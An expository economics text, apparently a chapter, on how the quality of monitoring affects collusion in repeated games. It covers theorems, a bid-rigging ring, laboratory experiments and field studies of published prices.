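Kim and Obara also describe an exception to Kandori's theorem. If conditions such as demand change from round to round, a better public signal can shrink the set of sustainable payoffs at a given discount factor, though it never shrinks the set that players can sustain as the discount factor approaches one. There are exceptions in other settings too. *Less is More* (Kandori and Obara, 2003) constructs a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the sustainable payoffs grow as the public signal becomes less sensitive to what the players do. *Information can wreck cooperation* (Kamada and Kominers, 2010) gives an example with private monitoring in which the set shrinks when players learn more about what the others can observe.

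### Detectability against impatience

Kandori's theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size. In *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky work out how good monitoring must be for players of a given patience. They measure how much a deviation changes the probability of each possible signal, as a fraction of that signal's normal probability. Squaring these changes and averaging them over the signals gives the deviation's detectability. For a report that is right with probability π, a defection has a detectability of

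(2π − 1)² / (π(1 − π)).

This is 7.1 for a report that is right 90 per cent of the time, 0.17 at 60 per cent and zero at 50 per cent, where the report is no more accurate than a coin toss.

Their main result is that in any equilibrium

gain from deviating ≤ √( δ / (1 − δ) × detectability × variance of the player's payoff ).

The left side is the player's gain from deviating in a single round, averaged over the game. The variance appears because rewards and punishments have to make payoffs vary. When monitoring is almost perfect, a very small variance is enough, which is why grim trigger can sustain cooperation under perfect monitoring without ever punishing anyone.

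Whether repetition helps therefore depends on the ratio of detectability to impatience (1 − δ). If the ratio is small enough, players in every equilibrium act roughly as they might in a single round. If it is large enough and all players see the same signals, they can sustain almost any payoffs that are better for everyone than a single-round equilibrium. This second result also requires other conditions, such as that no signal is extremely rare. At intermediate ratios, the outcome depends on the details of the game.

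Sugaya and Wolitzky apply the inequality to a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player loses 1. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a separate report on each player that is right 60 per cent of the time, their formula gives an upper limit of 0.87 on the players' average payoff. If the reports are right only 55 per cent of the time, detectability is about a quarter as large. To keep the same upper limit, the players need a discount factor of about 0.974, which also makes their impatience about a quarter as large.

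The limit holds however the players share their information. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove it for a game in which a neutral mediator collects every signal and privately tells each player what to do. This arrangement supports at least as much cooperation as any other way of distributing the same signals. Sellers who give all their records to one pricing service cannot sustain a high price if the combined records contain too little information about who cut prices. Pooling helps when the combined records are informative enough but each seller's own record is not.

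Patience raises the limit only slowly, because it enters under the square root. Wolitzky (2024) explains this in *Topics in Repeated Games*, a set of MIT lecture slides, using players who collect signals over many rounds before deciding whether to punish. With a discount factor of 0.99, they can wait about 100 rounds before the punishment comes too late to matter. Over that many rounds, random errors are large enough that a single defection has at most roughly a one in ten chance of changing whether they punish.

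The same trade-off affects pricing programs that act very quickly. The OECD's result that sellers can always sustain collusion as the delay before retaliation shrinks to zero assumes a perfectly transparent market. Wolitzky points out that when signals are noisy, shorter rounds reduce discounting but also give players less information in each round. A shop that reviews its sales every minute instead of every day is more patient from one round to the next, but it can learn almost nothing from a minute's sales about whether a rival has cut its price. If detectability falls as fast as impatience, the ratio between them stays the same, and typically only partial cooperation is possible.

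Private signals create a further difficulty. Suppose the two traders who exchange lychees for mangoes have agreed to ship good fruit, and each crate may spoil on the way independently of the other. A trader who opens a bad crate expects its partner to have kept the agreement, so it blames the journey. The partner doesn't know the crate was bad and carries on as before, so the trader does best to carry on too. But if nobody ever punishes a bad crate, each trader prefers to ship bad fruit. Wolitzky shows in a two-round example that this rules out cooperation in every equilibrium where each player has a single best choice, even if errors are extremely rare, although cooperation is easy when there are no errors at all.

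Players can get round the problem by randomising. For example, each can punish bad signals just often enough to leave the other indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Wolitzky thinks it debatable whether real players would do this. An indifferent player has no particular reason to punish at exactly the required rate, and any slight preference could change its choice.

### What the theorems leave open

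These results, like the threshold of 1/2, hold whether or not the players' gain is somebody else's loss. When fewer false alarms raise the average from 2.84 to 2.97, the teams on the computing cluster gain and nobody loses, but the two headphone shops gain the same amount at their customers' expense.

A larger set of possible payoffs also does not determine which outcome the players will reach, because mutual defection remains an equilibrium however good the monitoring is. Better signals can even make lopsided arrangements enforceable. With accurate records, A may be able to hold B to a bargain in which only A sometimes defects, and B might have been better off with noisy records.

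Predicting an outcome also requires an account of how the players arrive at it. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) gives one for a particular kind of learning program. Each program holds a belief about how its rivals behave, plays a near-best response to that belief for many rounds, and then tests the belief against what it observed. It replaces a belief that fails the test. It sometimes also replaces one that passes, but less often the more it expects to earn. The program with the lowest earnings is therefore the most likely to upset the current arrangement, and in the long run the market spends nearly all its time in arrangements where the lowest earner earns as much as possible.

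Wang and Wu apply this to firms that repeatedly choose their output. If the firms are patient enough, remember enough past signals and monitor accurately enough, suitable settings of the learning rule lead to collusion in every long-run outcome. Each firm then earns more than in the single-round equilibrium, and identical firms can come arbitrarily close to monopoly profits, although no program has their joint profit as its objective. A longer memory of public signals never lowers the payoff that the learning process selects for the worst-off firm.

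The result depends on the rule that programs with high earnings rarely experiment, and a program that explores differently may settle on a different outcome. The result also describes the limit in which experiments and testing errors become vanishingly rare. The rarer they are, the longer a market can stay in a competitive outcome before it reaches a collusive one.

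## Theory: when more visibility weakens a cartel

Some cartels have deliberately limited what their members know about each other. *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) describes meetings of European producers of isostatic graphite, an industrial material. The Italian group passed round a calculator, and each firm secretly entered its sales, so everyone saw only the total. Each firm could then work out its own market share but nobody else's. If monitoring only helped cartels, as Stigler's theory suggests, the members should have wanted each other's figures.

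Sugaya and Wolitzky argue that information about rivals can weaken a cartel because it shows each member where and when cheating would be most profitable. The same information also makes collusion easier by exposing secret price cuts and letting the cartel fit its prices to market conditions. In a standard illustration, two sellers must each bring either ice cream or umbrellas to a park. Without a weather forecast, one can bring ice cream and the other umbrellas, and each has an even chance of being the only seller with the right goods. With a forecast, both bring whatever will be in demand and have to share the trade at a lower price.

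### Cartels that divide the market

In Sugaya and Wolitzky's model, each firm has a home market that it can serve at least as cheaply as anyone else. Demand and costs change over time. The cartel earns most if every firm charges the monopoly price at home and stays out of the other markets. European and North American makers of choline chloride, for example, agreed to leave each other's markets.

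The model's main result holds under four conditions. Each firm can always tell when another has entered its home market. Each firm needs to know only its own costs and home demand to set its best home price. Firms know one another's costs, so they can punish a cheat as harshly as possible by selling at cost. The fourth, a technical condition, is that a signal about one price does not directly reveal other prices, demand or costs. Extra information about rivals then doesn't help firms catch cheats or set home prices, so only a cheat can profit from it. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that giving firms more informative signals never lowers the discount factor needed to sustain the arrangement, and under some further conditions raises it.

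In one of Sugaya and Wolitzky's examples, demand in each market is either high or low. Firms see total industry sales, but exactly half of the markets are always in high demand, so the total doesn't reveal which ones. A firm that wants to raid the others' markets can either undercut the low-demand price everywhere, or undercut the high-demand price and win only the markets where demand is high. If it can see every firm's past prices and sales, it can charge just less than the local price in each market. Their formulas imply that full information makes a raid about a fifth more profitable and raises the discount factor needed to deter it from 0.79 to 0.82. These figures use the costs and demand from their graph, with ten firms and a 90% chance that a market's demand stays the same from one period to the next.

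Kandori's theorem does not rule this out, because it depends on players being able to act on a noisier version of a shared signal. An agreement cannot make a firm ignore what it has learned privately about a rival's market.

When firms can't always detect a raid, some transparency helps the cartel. Sugaya and Wolitzky model this with two firms and a level of transparency between 0 and 1. A higher level makes a firm more likely to notice a raid on its market, but also lets it learn more about demand in the other's market. The cartel requires the same patience from firms at 0 and at 1, and less at any level in between. At 1, a firm can wait to raid until it is certain that demand in the other market is high. At 0, it has to guess, but a raid that wins no customers goes unnoticed, so a wrong guess has no consequences. In between, a firm may guess wrong and still be caught. The best level for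 the cartel is lower when demand changes slowly, because a firm can then learn more about its rival's current demand from the rival's past sales.

Privacy can matter even if demand and costs never change. Suppose a firm has to keep its price low to deter a rival from entering, but is too impatient to do so unless it can charge a high price in the next round. If the rival sees the pattern, it enters whenever a high price is due. If a mediator tells only the first firm which rounds have a high price, the rival expects one no more than half the time and stays out. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove this only for discount factors between 0.148 and 0.149, though they also give a version where one firm is much more patient. The example shows the effect is possible but gives little reason to think it is common.

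The European copper plumbing tube cartel, which ran from 1988 to 2001, fits the main model better. In each national market, a leader decided on price changes. Raids were easy to spot, at least until 1995, because tubes had to carry a certification label for the country where they were sold. At first, a spreadsheet listed each producer's deliveries by country. From 1998, the members reported to a statistical bureau that gave them only totals, so they shared less detail even though they had a better way to collect it.

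The wider evidence is weak, as Sugaya and Wolitzky acknowledge. Three of four cartels that relied heavily on totals divided markets in this way, compared with ten of the twenty others in the same survey, but the difference is not statistically significant. Another possible explanation for relying on totals is that firms report more honestly if their rivals won't see the figures. Sugaya and Wolitzky reply that their explanation works even when a cartel can check its members' books, as the vitamins and plasterboard cartels did.

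### Hiding the winning bid

Cartels that rig auctions face the same problem, because a member that knows the winning bid in advance knows exactly what to undercut. Suppose two firms, each with a cost of 80, take turns winning a regular contract, and the town that awards it will pay at most 100. The town publishes all the bids afterwards. If either firm breaks the agreement, both bid 80 from then on and make no profit.

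If the winner bids 100 and the other firm knows this, the other can bid just under 100 and gain about 20. If it waits instead, it earns 20 in the next round and in every second round after that, which is worth

20δ + 20δ³ + 20δ⁵ + … = 20δ / (1 − δ²).

This is at least 20 when δ is at least 0.62. Agreeing on a lower bid would not help. At 95, for example, the gain from undercutting and the value of waiting both fall by a quarter.

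Now suppose the designated winner secretly picks its bid at random, with every amount between 90 and 100 equally likely. Its average profit falls to 15. A firm that undercuts with a bid of b wins with probability (100 − b) / 10 and earns b − 80 if it wins. A bid of 99 earns 19 one time in ten, and a bid of 95 earns 15 half the time. Its best bid is 90, which earns 10 for certain. Waiting its turn is worth 15δ / (1 − δ²), which is at least 10 when δ is at least 0.50.

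This assumes that the winner follows the random rule, but it has a reason not to. If it draws 90, it would rather bid just under 100, because the other firm has agreed to bid higher than that. *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2024) solves this with a mediator, who draws the bid and tells only the winner. Once the town publishes the bids, the mediator can see whether the winner bid that number. If it didn't, the mediator tells everyone to bid at cost from the next auction on.

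The threat also has to be strong enough. At a discount factor of 0.50, a winner that draws 90 and bids almost 100 gains 10 and loses future profits worth only 5. It keeps to this rule only if the discount factor is at least 0.63, slightly higher than if the bid were known. In a two-firm version of the model, Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner (2021) derive a better rule, under which high bids are more likely. In this example, at a discount factor of 0.52, the winner bids 100 about two times in three and otherwise between 93 and 100. Neither firm then gains by cheating, and the average bid is almost 99. The cartel can therefore work with less patient members while giving up very little profit.

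With three or more firms, the cartel doesn't need the mediator. Two losing firms each send the winner a secret random number between 0 and 1. The winner adds them, drops the whole-number part of the sum, and uses the remaining fraction to look up its bid. After the auction, the two firms reveal their numbers so everyone can check the bid. Neither firm could have predicted the bid, because each knew only one of the numbers.

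The scheme works only if the town publishes the losing bids. Otherwise, a firm that is supposed to lose can bid just under 100 every time. If it loses, nobody finds out, and if it wins, it earns almost 20. Deterring this under the uniform rule requires a discount factor of 0.69. Kawai and colleagues prove that secret random bids do not help a rotating cartel when the town publishes only the winning bid and the winner's name. A buyer that suspects collusion may therefore get lower prices by withholding the losing bids.

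### The Kumatori ring

Kawai and colleagues based their model on a ring of building contractors in the Japanese town of Kumatori, whose methods came out in court. The members took turns winning the town's contracts. In most auctions, the lowest two bids were close, with an average gap of less than 1 per cent of the reserve price, the most the town would pay. In August 2006, members of the ring were invited to bid for a public housing complex with a reserve price of 657 million yen, about 17 times the average for their other contracts.

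As an extra precaution, the director of the contractors' cooperative, whose own firm was to win, had the project plans collected from the other four bidders straight after the site briefing so that they couldn't estimate the cost. They got the plans back the day before the auction. The ring usually told its members what to bid two days ahead, but this time an organiser waited until the day itself and showed each of them a slip of paper with a figure above 700 million yen. Nobody told them that the winner would bid 630 million. They bid between 705 and 723 million. According to the court, the organisers set the losing bids that high to make the winning bid hard to guess.

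Kawai and colleagues then estimated the value of secrecy to the ring. They assumed nine firms, costs of 75 per cent of the reserve price and an annual discount factor of 0.9. If the losers had known the winning bid, the ring could have charged at most about 545 million yen for the housing complex without tempting them to undercut it. The actual bid lies well within the range that the ring's secret scheme allows. Secrecy raises the ring's expected long-run profits by about 56 per cent, from 525 million to 820 million yen.

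That figure depends heavily on how often very large contracts come up. In the model, the ring can charge the full reserve price on contracts of up to 211 million yen without secrecy, so the whole gain comes from larger ones. The housing complex was the only contract that large in the data. The organisers also chose the bid of 630 million themselves, and nothing in the court's account suggests a random draw. The case is therefore better evidence that cartels hide bids than that they randomise them.

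### A duller alarm can be a better test

A noisier signal can also help cooperation. In Kandori and Obara's *Less is More*, players come close to full cooperation as their shared signal becomes less sensitive to what they do. This does not contradict Kandori's theorem, which covers strategies that depend only on the shared signal. *Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited* (Kandori and Obara, 2006) studies private strategies, which also depend on a player's own past moves.

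For example, suppose two agents share a computing cluster with an overload alarm. Now and then, one of them deliberately takes too much as a test, and it punishes the other only if the alarm goes off during the test. Suppose the alarm sounds in 10 per cent of tests when the other agent keeps to its share and in 60 per cent when the other agent also takes too much. The alarm is then six times as likely to sound if the other agent is cheating. A more sensitive alarm might sound in 40 per cent and 70 per cent of tests, because the test alone often sets it off. It would be less than twice as likely to sound if the other agent is cheating, so it would be weaker evidence of cheating.

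The agents must run these tests at random, so they need to be willing to defect in some rounds and cooperate in others. Wolitzky's doubt about whether real players would do this applies here too.

### What rivals see and what customers see

Publishing prices informs customers as well as rivals. *Collusion in Markets with Imperfect Price Information on Both Sides* (Schultz 2017) models two firms that each detect the other's price with some probability and sell to customers who may see prices before they buy. In the model, collusion becomes easier as firms become more likely to detect each other's prices, but harder as customers become more likely to see them.

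A simple calculation shows how large the two effects can be. Suppose the two headphone shops agree on a margin of €60. Customers prefer one shop or the other to varying degrees, and those who don't compare prices split evenly between them. As in Schultz's model, the shops would earn a lower margin in a single round of competition when more customers compare prices. Suppose that margin is €20 if all customers compare prices and €40 if half do.

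If all customers compare prices, a shop that cuts its margin to €40 wins all of them and raises its profit, averaged over every customer in the market, from €30 to €40. If half compare, its best cut is to €50, which raises its profit only to €31.25. A price war reduces each shop's profit to €10 if everyone compares and to €20 if half do. Customers' information therefore increases the temptation much more than the punishment. Putting these figures into the formula T / (T + qD), where q is the chance that the other shop detects a cut, gives these thresholds:

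| Customers who compare prices | Chance that the rival detects a cut | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 100% | 0.11 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.33 |

If both kinds of visibility rise from 50 to 100 per cent, the threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.33 and collusion becomes harder. But if 90 per cent of customers already compare prices and the shops detect only a quarter of each other's cuts, making everything visible lowers the threshold from 0.63 to 0.33 and makes collusion easier, because the shops gain much more information than their customers do.

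Schultz shows that making prices more visible to both firms and customers can make collusion harder. In two standard models of how information spreads, this happens when firms are easier to inform than customers. Firms then already know most of each other's prices, so more transparency mainly informs customers. A public price feed is therefore more likely to lower prices where sellers already watch one another closely, as Melbourne's petrol retailers did through a private data service.

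### An intermediary that tells sellers only part of what it knows

Competing sellers sometimes buy their pricing software from the same company, which can then choose what each of them learns. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, work out what such an intermediary should reveal to maximise its clients' joint profit. In their basic model, the clients sell identical products and see all past prices, but only the intermediary knows the current level of demand. It sends every seller the same message and recommends a price, which they can ignore.

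Sellers are most tempted to undercut when demand is high, because they can win a larger market today while the future profits they risk stay the same. If they can see demand, a cartel may have to lower its price in a boom to stop them from undercutting. The intermediary can avoid this by hiding exactly how high demand is in a boom. When demand is below a certain cutoff, it announces the level and recommends the monopoly price. When demand is above the cutoff, it reveals only that fact and recommends the price a monopolist with the same information would charge.

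For example, suppose two sellers have no costs and together sell s − p units at a price of p. The demand level s is equally likely to be anywhere between 10 and 30, and the discount factor is 0.55. Under Sugaya and Wolitzky's conditions, the intermediary announces demand only when s is below about 15.3.

| Level of demand s | Monopoly price | Best cartel price if sellers see demand | Price with the intermediary |
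|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 16 | 8 | 8 | 11.3 |
| 22 | 11 | 5.5 | 11.3 |
| 30 | 15 | 3.4 | 11.3 |

The sellers' joint profit averages 105 a round with the intermediary and about 74 if they see demand. A monopolist that always knew demand would earn 108. When s is 16, the recommended price is above the monopoly price and the sellers earn less than they could have. They benefit overall because they then cannot infer demand from the same recommendation when s is 30. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that, at every level of demand, customers pay at least as much under this policy as they would if the sellers saw demand.

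They also find that a more accurate intermediary is worse for customers when demand is linear, as it is here, and its level is uncertain. In earlier models, including one of their own, better predictions of demand could help customers, but sellers in those models saw all of the software's information. When sellers' costs are uncertain instead, better information can help customers even if the intermediary hides part of it.

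The best policy depends on the market. If demand tends to persist, the intermediary reveals less after a boom, because sellers already expect demand to be high. If the products differ, undercutting wins fewer customers, and the intermediary may do best by hiding only a middle range of demand. In that case, it announces the strongest booms and recommends a price below the monopoly level to prevent undercutting.

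Sugaya and Wolitzky compare the model with RealPage, which supplies pricing software to American landlords. RealPage has better data than its clients, gives them price recommendations without the underlying data, and discourages them from overriding its prices. But Sugaya and Wolitzky have no direct evidence that RealPage withholds data to prevent undercutting, and the reason given in the US government's complaint is reducing antitrust risk. The model also assumes that every seller uses the software, but many landlords don't.

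The policy that would be best for customers also hides information. Sugaya and Wolitzky find that when demand is linear and its level is uncertain, the intermediary should tell sellers only whether demand is above or below a cutoff. Sellers then charge the monopoly price for the lower range, but when they learn that demand is high, undercutting is so tempting that the cartel has to charge less than the monopoly price.

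## Experiments with people: does seeing others' actions raise cooperation?

Theory identifies the best outcome that players could sustain, given what they see of one another. Real players may do worse, or cooperate where theory predicts they won't. Experimenters can test how people behave by keeping the payoffs fixed and changing only what players see, which is hard to do in a real market.

### Adding noise to a shared signal

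Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, had 240 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player earned 25 points a round if both cooperated and 16 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 28 and the other player 15. Each round had a one-in-ten chance of being the last, so the discount factor was 0.9. With perfect monitoring, cooperation at these payoffs requires a discount factor of only 0.25, so it should be easy to sustain.

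After each round, both players saw the same number, which included a random error. Without the error, it was 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had defected and 16 if both had defected. The average size of the error was 0, 1, 4 or 10 points, depending on the version of the game. Players learned their earnings only when the game ended, so they could not use them to work out what the other player had done.

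Large errors made defections hard to spot. Suppose a player who has cooperated treats any number below 19 as a sign that the other has defected. This rule is right 82 per cent of the time when the average error is 1 point, 61 per cent when it is 4 points, and 55 per cent when it is 10 points. Aoyagi and Fréchette added two versions for comparison. In one, players saw no number. In the other, they saw every move exactly but got a new partner each round, so nobody could reward or punish anyone.

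The table shows average payoffs on a scale from 0 (both players always defect) to 1 (both always cooperate). The theoretical maximum assumes that both players use the same strategy and react only to the shared number.

| Average error | How often the rule above is right | Theoretical maximum | Payoff players earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 | 0.85 |
| 1 point | 82% | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 4 points | 61% | 0.49 | 0.70 |
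| 10 points | 55% | 0 | 0.47 |
| No number shown | – | 0 | 0.27 |
| None, but a new partner every round | 100% | 0 | 0.42 |

Payoffs fell each time the noise increased, as the theory predicts. Players in all versions earned about the same in their first game, but by the third game earnings clearly differed between versions. By the last game, 85 per cent of players in the three versions with the least noise opened by cooperating, compared with 41 per cent in the others.

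The theory predicted the direction of the effect well but the size of payoffs badly. Players earned less than the predicted maximum when the signal was good and more when it was poor. Aoyagi and Fréchette suggest that occasional mistakes could explain both results. Mistakes lower payoffs when the best plan is to cooperate nearly all the time, because they are usually defections, and raise payoffs when the best plan is to defect, because they are usually acts of cooperation.

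Few players seem to have used grim trigger. In most versions, a player's choice depended on the latest number and hardly at all on earlier ones. Even when players could see each other's moves exactly, those who had cooperated while the other defected chose to cooperate again 43 per cent of the time.

### Forgiving a signal that errs

In that experiment, the noise often hid a defection completely, and players could never tell from the single number who had defected. Aoyagi and colleagues studied a game with milder noise, in which each signal is about one particular player and is right nine times in ten. Besides the public and private versions, they ran one with perfect monitoring. The expected payoffs were the same in all three, and the chance of the game ending was again one in ten. Each of the 206 participants at New York University played only one version. The first two rows of the table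 cover the last four games of each session, when players had experience.

| | Perfect monitoring | Public signals | Private signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Cooperated again after cooperating and seeing a bad signal | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| Returned to cooperation after defecting and seeing a good signal | 22% | 47% | 35% |
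| Estimated share of players with lenient strategies | 33% | 48% | 51% |

These figures come from the 2015 version of the study. In the 2019 published version, Aoyagi and colleagues also report cooperation in every treatment, with players using more lenient and more complex strategies under noise.

Players with noisy public signals cooperated more than players with perfect monitoring, who saw everything, and the difference is statistically significant. Private signals did not measurably reduce cooperation compared with perfect monitoring. When both players cooperate, at least one of the two public signals is wrong in 19 per cent of rounds, so two players using grim trigger would keep only 37 per cent of what steady cooperation adds to their payoffs. Many players avoided this loss by ignoring a single bad signal.

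Their strategies also became more complex. Under perfect monitoring, the two most common cooperative strategies were grim trigger and tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. With private signals, the most common cooperative strategy was to keep a running score, adding a point for each good signal and subtracting one for each bad signal, within limits of +2 and −2. Players using it cooperated while the score was zero or higher. About a fifth of players seem to have used this strategy. Between 19 and 31 per cent of players in each version always defected.

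The cooperation under private signals is harder to explain, because in theory it is possible only if players randomise in a finely balanced way. In the simplest such equilibrium, players react more strongly to noisy signals. Their cooperation rate should be higher after a good signal than after a bad one by 29 percentage points under perfect monitoring and by 37 under noise. The actual gaps were 35 points under perfect monitoring, 25 with public signals and 30 with private ones, so players reacted less to noisy signals. Another possible explanation doesn't require any individual to randomise. Players were matched at random, and some always defected while others cooperated until they saw several bad signals. To a player who doesn't know which type they have met, this mix looks much like a single partner who randomises.

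Less visibility therefore reduces cooperation when noise leaves players little idea of what happened, as with an average error of 10 points. But when signals are usually right and point to a particular player, people can make up for the errors by forgiving.

The same habit can cancel the benefit of better information. In *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) gave players two public signals, one about each player, that were each wrong a fifth of the time. In one version, the errors were independent. In the other, the two signals always matched if both players had made the same move, so a mismatch proved that only one had defected. A lone defection produced a mismatch 68 per cent of the time. In this version, players can sustain full cooperation by defecting for ever after a mismatch, which requires a discount factor of at least 0.54. The experiment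 used 0.8. With independent errors, no equilibrium based on the public signals supports cooperation.

Bao and colleagues let partners chat for two minutes before each game. More than half of the players then used the information in the mismatches, but cooperation was no higher than with independent errors. Most of those who watched for mismatches never forgave one, so they triggered many punishments. Players who could never be sure of a defection were more lenient.

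Cooperation is also harder for people who keep changing partners, because they see their current partner's move but not what happened in other pairs. In an experiment by Duffy and Ochs, whose results Aoyagi and colleagues reproduce, fixed pairs learned to cooperate, but people who met a new partner from their group each round did not, even in groups of six. In Camera and Casari (2017), *Monitoring institutions in indefinitely repeated games*, access to information about past conduct did not raise cooperation. Anonymous group members could pay for information about the people they met, or pay to create a public record of each person's conduct, and they used both options.

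### Copying the most profitable rival

Market experiments often produce the opposite of what Stigler's theory suggests. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2000), in *Does information about competitors' actions increase or decrease competition in experimental oligopoly markets?*, put 96 people in Berlin into markets of four sellers for 40 rounds. All participants knew the demand and cost conditions and had a calculator that worked out the profit from any choice. In half of the markets, sellers learned only the average of their rivals' choices. In the rest, they also saw each rival's choice and profit.

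When sellers chose quantities, the extra information lowered the average price in the last 20 rounds from 76 to 52. The sellers' cost was 2, the equilibrium price for a single round was 76.5, and the price that maximised their joint profit was 151. All six groups with the extra information produced more than any group without it. When sellers chose prices instead, the average price fell only from 45 to 41, a difference that was not statistically significant.

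Huck and colleagues attribute the result for quantities to imitation. Suppose all four sellers produce the single-round equilibrium quantity of 74.5 and earn 5,550 each. If one raises its output to 89.4, the price falls and its own profit drops to about 5,330. The other three sellers' profits fall further, to about 4,810, so the seller that expanded now earns the most. If the others copy it, each seller earns only 2,664. In the experiment, half of the choices came within a tenth of what copying the most profitable seller would imply. Only a third came that close to the most profitable response to the rivals' last choices.

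In a price history, imitation and punishment can look alike, since in both cases one seller raises output and the others follow. If a seller then cuts back, a rival that expanded only as a punishment can cut back too, which restores the higher price. An imitator does not, because the seller that cut back now earns less than the rest and is not worth copying. Punishment protects a high price by making expansion unprofitable for the seller that starts it, while imitation spreads the expansion and drives the price down.

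A punisher has to see what its rivals did, but an imitator also has to see, or work out, who earned most. Huck and colleagues cite an experiment with three sellers by Offerman, Potters and Sonnemans in which competition was slightly weaker when sellers saw each other's quantities but not profits. In an earlier study of quantity-setting, *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly* (1999), Huck, Normann and Oechssler found that sellers competed harder when they had information about rivals' quantities and profits, and less hard when they had information about demand and costs.

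These experiments are a weak test of Stigler's theory. The number of rounds was fixed and known, and no group in the 2000 study colluded, so nobody had a high price to defend by punishing. The number of sellers probably mattered. In the experiments that Huck and colleagues review, two sellers often collude in quantity-setting markets, three rarely do and four almost never do.

### What changes after a hundred rounds

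The length of the game matters too. In *From Imitation to Collusion*, Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013) ran markets with two or three sellers for 1,200 rounds of four seconds each. The 72 participants did not know how quantities affected profits, but after every round they saw each seller's quantity and profit. They changed partners after rounds 400 and 800.

Sellers first copied the most profitable rival, and within 25 rounds the markets were close to the competitive outcome. After about 100 rounds the trend had reversed. With two sellers, the median price rose from 14 in the first 50 rounds to 107 in the last 400, compared with a cost of 10 and a single-round equilibrium price of 20. With three sellers, it rose from 12.5 to 18.7, above the equilibrium price of 15.

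By then, most sellers had stopped copying the winner and were moving towards their rivals' average quantity. This rule punishes a seller that expands, because the others expand too and the gain disappears. It also allows forgiveness, because when a seller cuts back, the others follow and everyone earns more. A quiz with cash rewards confirmed that sellers colluded this way without working out their most profitable response to each other. Every market had full visibility, so the experiment cannot show what would have happened with less. It does show that the same information can first increase competition and later support collusion, depending on how sellers use it.

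### Villages that monitor shared resources

Outside the laboratory, the clearest evidence concerns shared resources such as forests and water, which users can ruin by each taking too much. Slough, Rubenson and colleagues (2021), in *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*, combined field experiments from six countries in Africa, Asia, and Latin America and the Caribbean. The experiments were coordinated through EGAP, a network that runs matching trials in several places. According to EGAP's *Citizen Monitoring and Natural Resource Management* (2020), they tested whether community monitors protect shared resources better when the monitors have more responsibilities and resources. Community monitoring significantly reduced use of the shared resources. According to EGAP's summary, it also increased users' knowledge of how to manage them and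 satisfaction with them.

The trials show that monitoring can help under very different conditions, but they don't isolate the effect of being seen. The communities gained both information and monitors with assigned duties. Some users may have taken less because they learned more about the resource, not because they feared a response from their neighbours.

Communities also have to adopt monitoring before it can help. In a field experiment in the Brazilian state of Ceará, researchers introduced groundwater monitoring in 80 communities, but few took it up. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* found that communities were less likely to adopt it when coordination was difficult for their leaders or members.

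Dubois, Farolfi and colleagues (2020), in *Contrasting effects of information sharing on common-pool resource extraction behavior*, compared a rule that made players of a shared-resource game share information with two arrangements that let them choose whether to share. They found that voluntary sharing could lead players to take less on average than the compulsory rule did. On the computing cluster, letting agents choose whether to publish their use might therefore work better than publishing every agent's use.

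### From students to software

A program's tolerance of false alarms depends on how its developers built or trained it, whereas the students' tolerance was their own habit. A noisy price feed could therefore end collusion between two sellers whose programs follow grim trigger, but leave the high price in place between two whose programs keep a running score. We cannot predict from experiments with people which kind of program sellers will use.

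People also bring motives into the laboratory that a program may lack. Aoyagi and Fréchette's players earned 42% of the gains from cooperation even with a new partner every round, although a player who cared only about its own payoff would have defected. A program trained purely to maximise its profit may not show this generosity. In the market experiments, a formula stood in for the buyers, so high prices hurt nobody. The results therefore cannot show whether concern for customers would have kept the sellers from charging high prices.

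Short games are a particularly poor guide to programs that act often. A shop that reviews its price every minute completes 40 rounds in 40 minutes and 1,200 in 20 hours. The experiment by Friedman and colleagues would have shown strong competition if it had stopped after 50 rounds. Programs may learn differently from people, but a test that covers only their first hour could be just as misleading.

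The programs also see different information than the students did. Posted prices usually show a rival's price cuts but not its profits. That is enough information for a program to punish a rival, but only part of what it needs to copy the most successful one. The extra competition that Huck and colleagues found when sellers saw each other's profits may be weaker in such markets.

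## Field studies: what happened when prices were published

Governments sometimes order the sellers in a market to publish their prices. Economists treat such an order as a natural experiment because the sellers, the product and the buyers stay the same while the information improves. The order usually informs both rivals and customers. In Schultz's model, informing rivals and informing customers have opposite effects on prices, so prices could rise or fall, and studies of actual markets have found both.

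Prices also move for other reasons, such as the cost of oil. Most of these studies therefore use a difference-in-differences design, which compares the price change in the affected market with the change in a similar market that had no new rule. If petrol falls by 5 cents a litre in the country with the rule and by 2 cents in a neighbouring country, the estimated effect of the rule is a 3-cent drop. The estimate is wrong if something else that affects prices, such as a price war, happened in only one of the two countries.

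### Markets where publication raised prices

Ready-mixed concrete sets within hours, so builders can buy it only from plants nearby. Danish producers used to negotiate discounts with each builder in private. In 1993 the competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms had actually charged for certain grades, hoping to strengthen competition. Within a year, prices of the published grades rose by 15 to 20 per cent, according to Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*

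Their explanation resembles Stigler's. A producer that gave one builder a discount could no longer hide it from the others, so discounts became less attractive. The main rival explanation is a building boom. Albæk and colleagues checked this with figures for the county of Aarhus, where they followed the prices of four plants. Between the first and second quarters of 1994, the floor area of newly started buildings rose by 75 per cent in Denmark but by only 23 per cent in Aarhus, so a local boom cannot explain the unusual price movements there.

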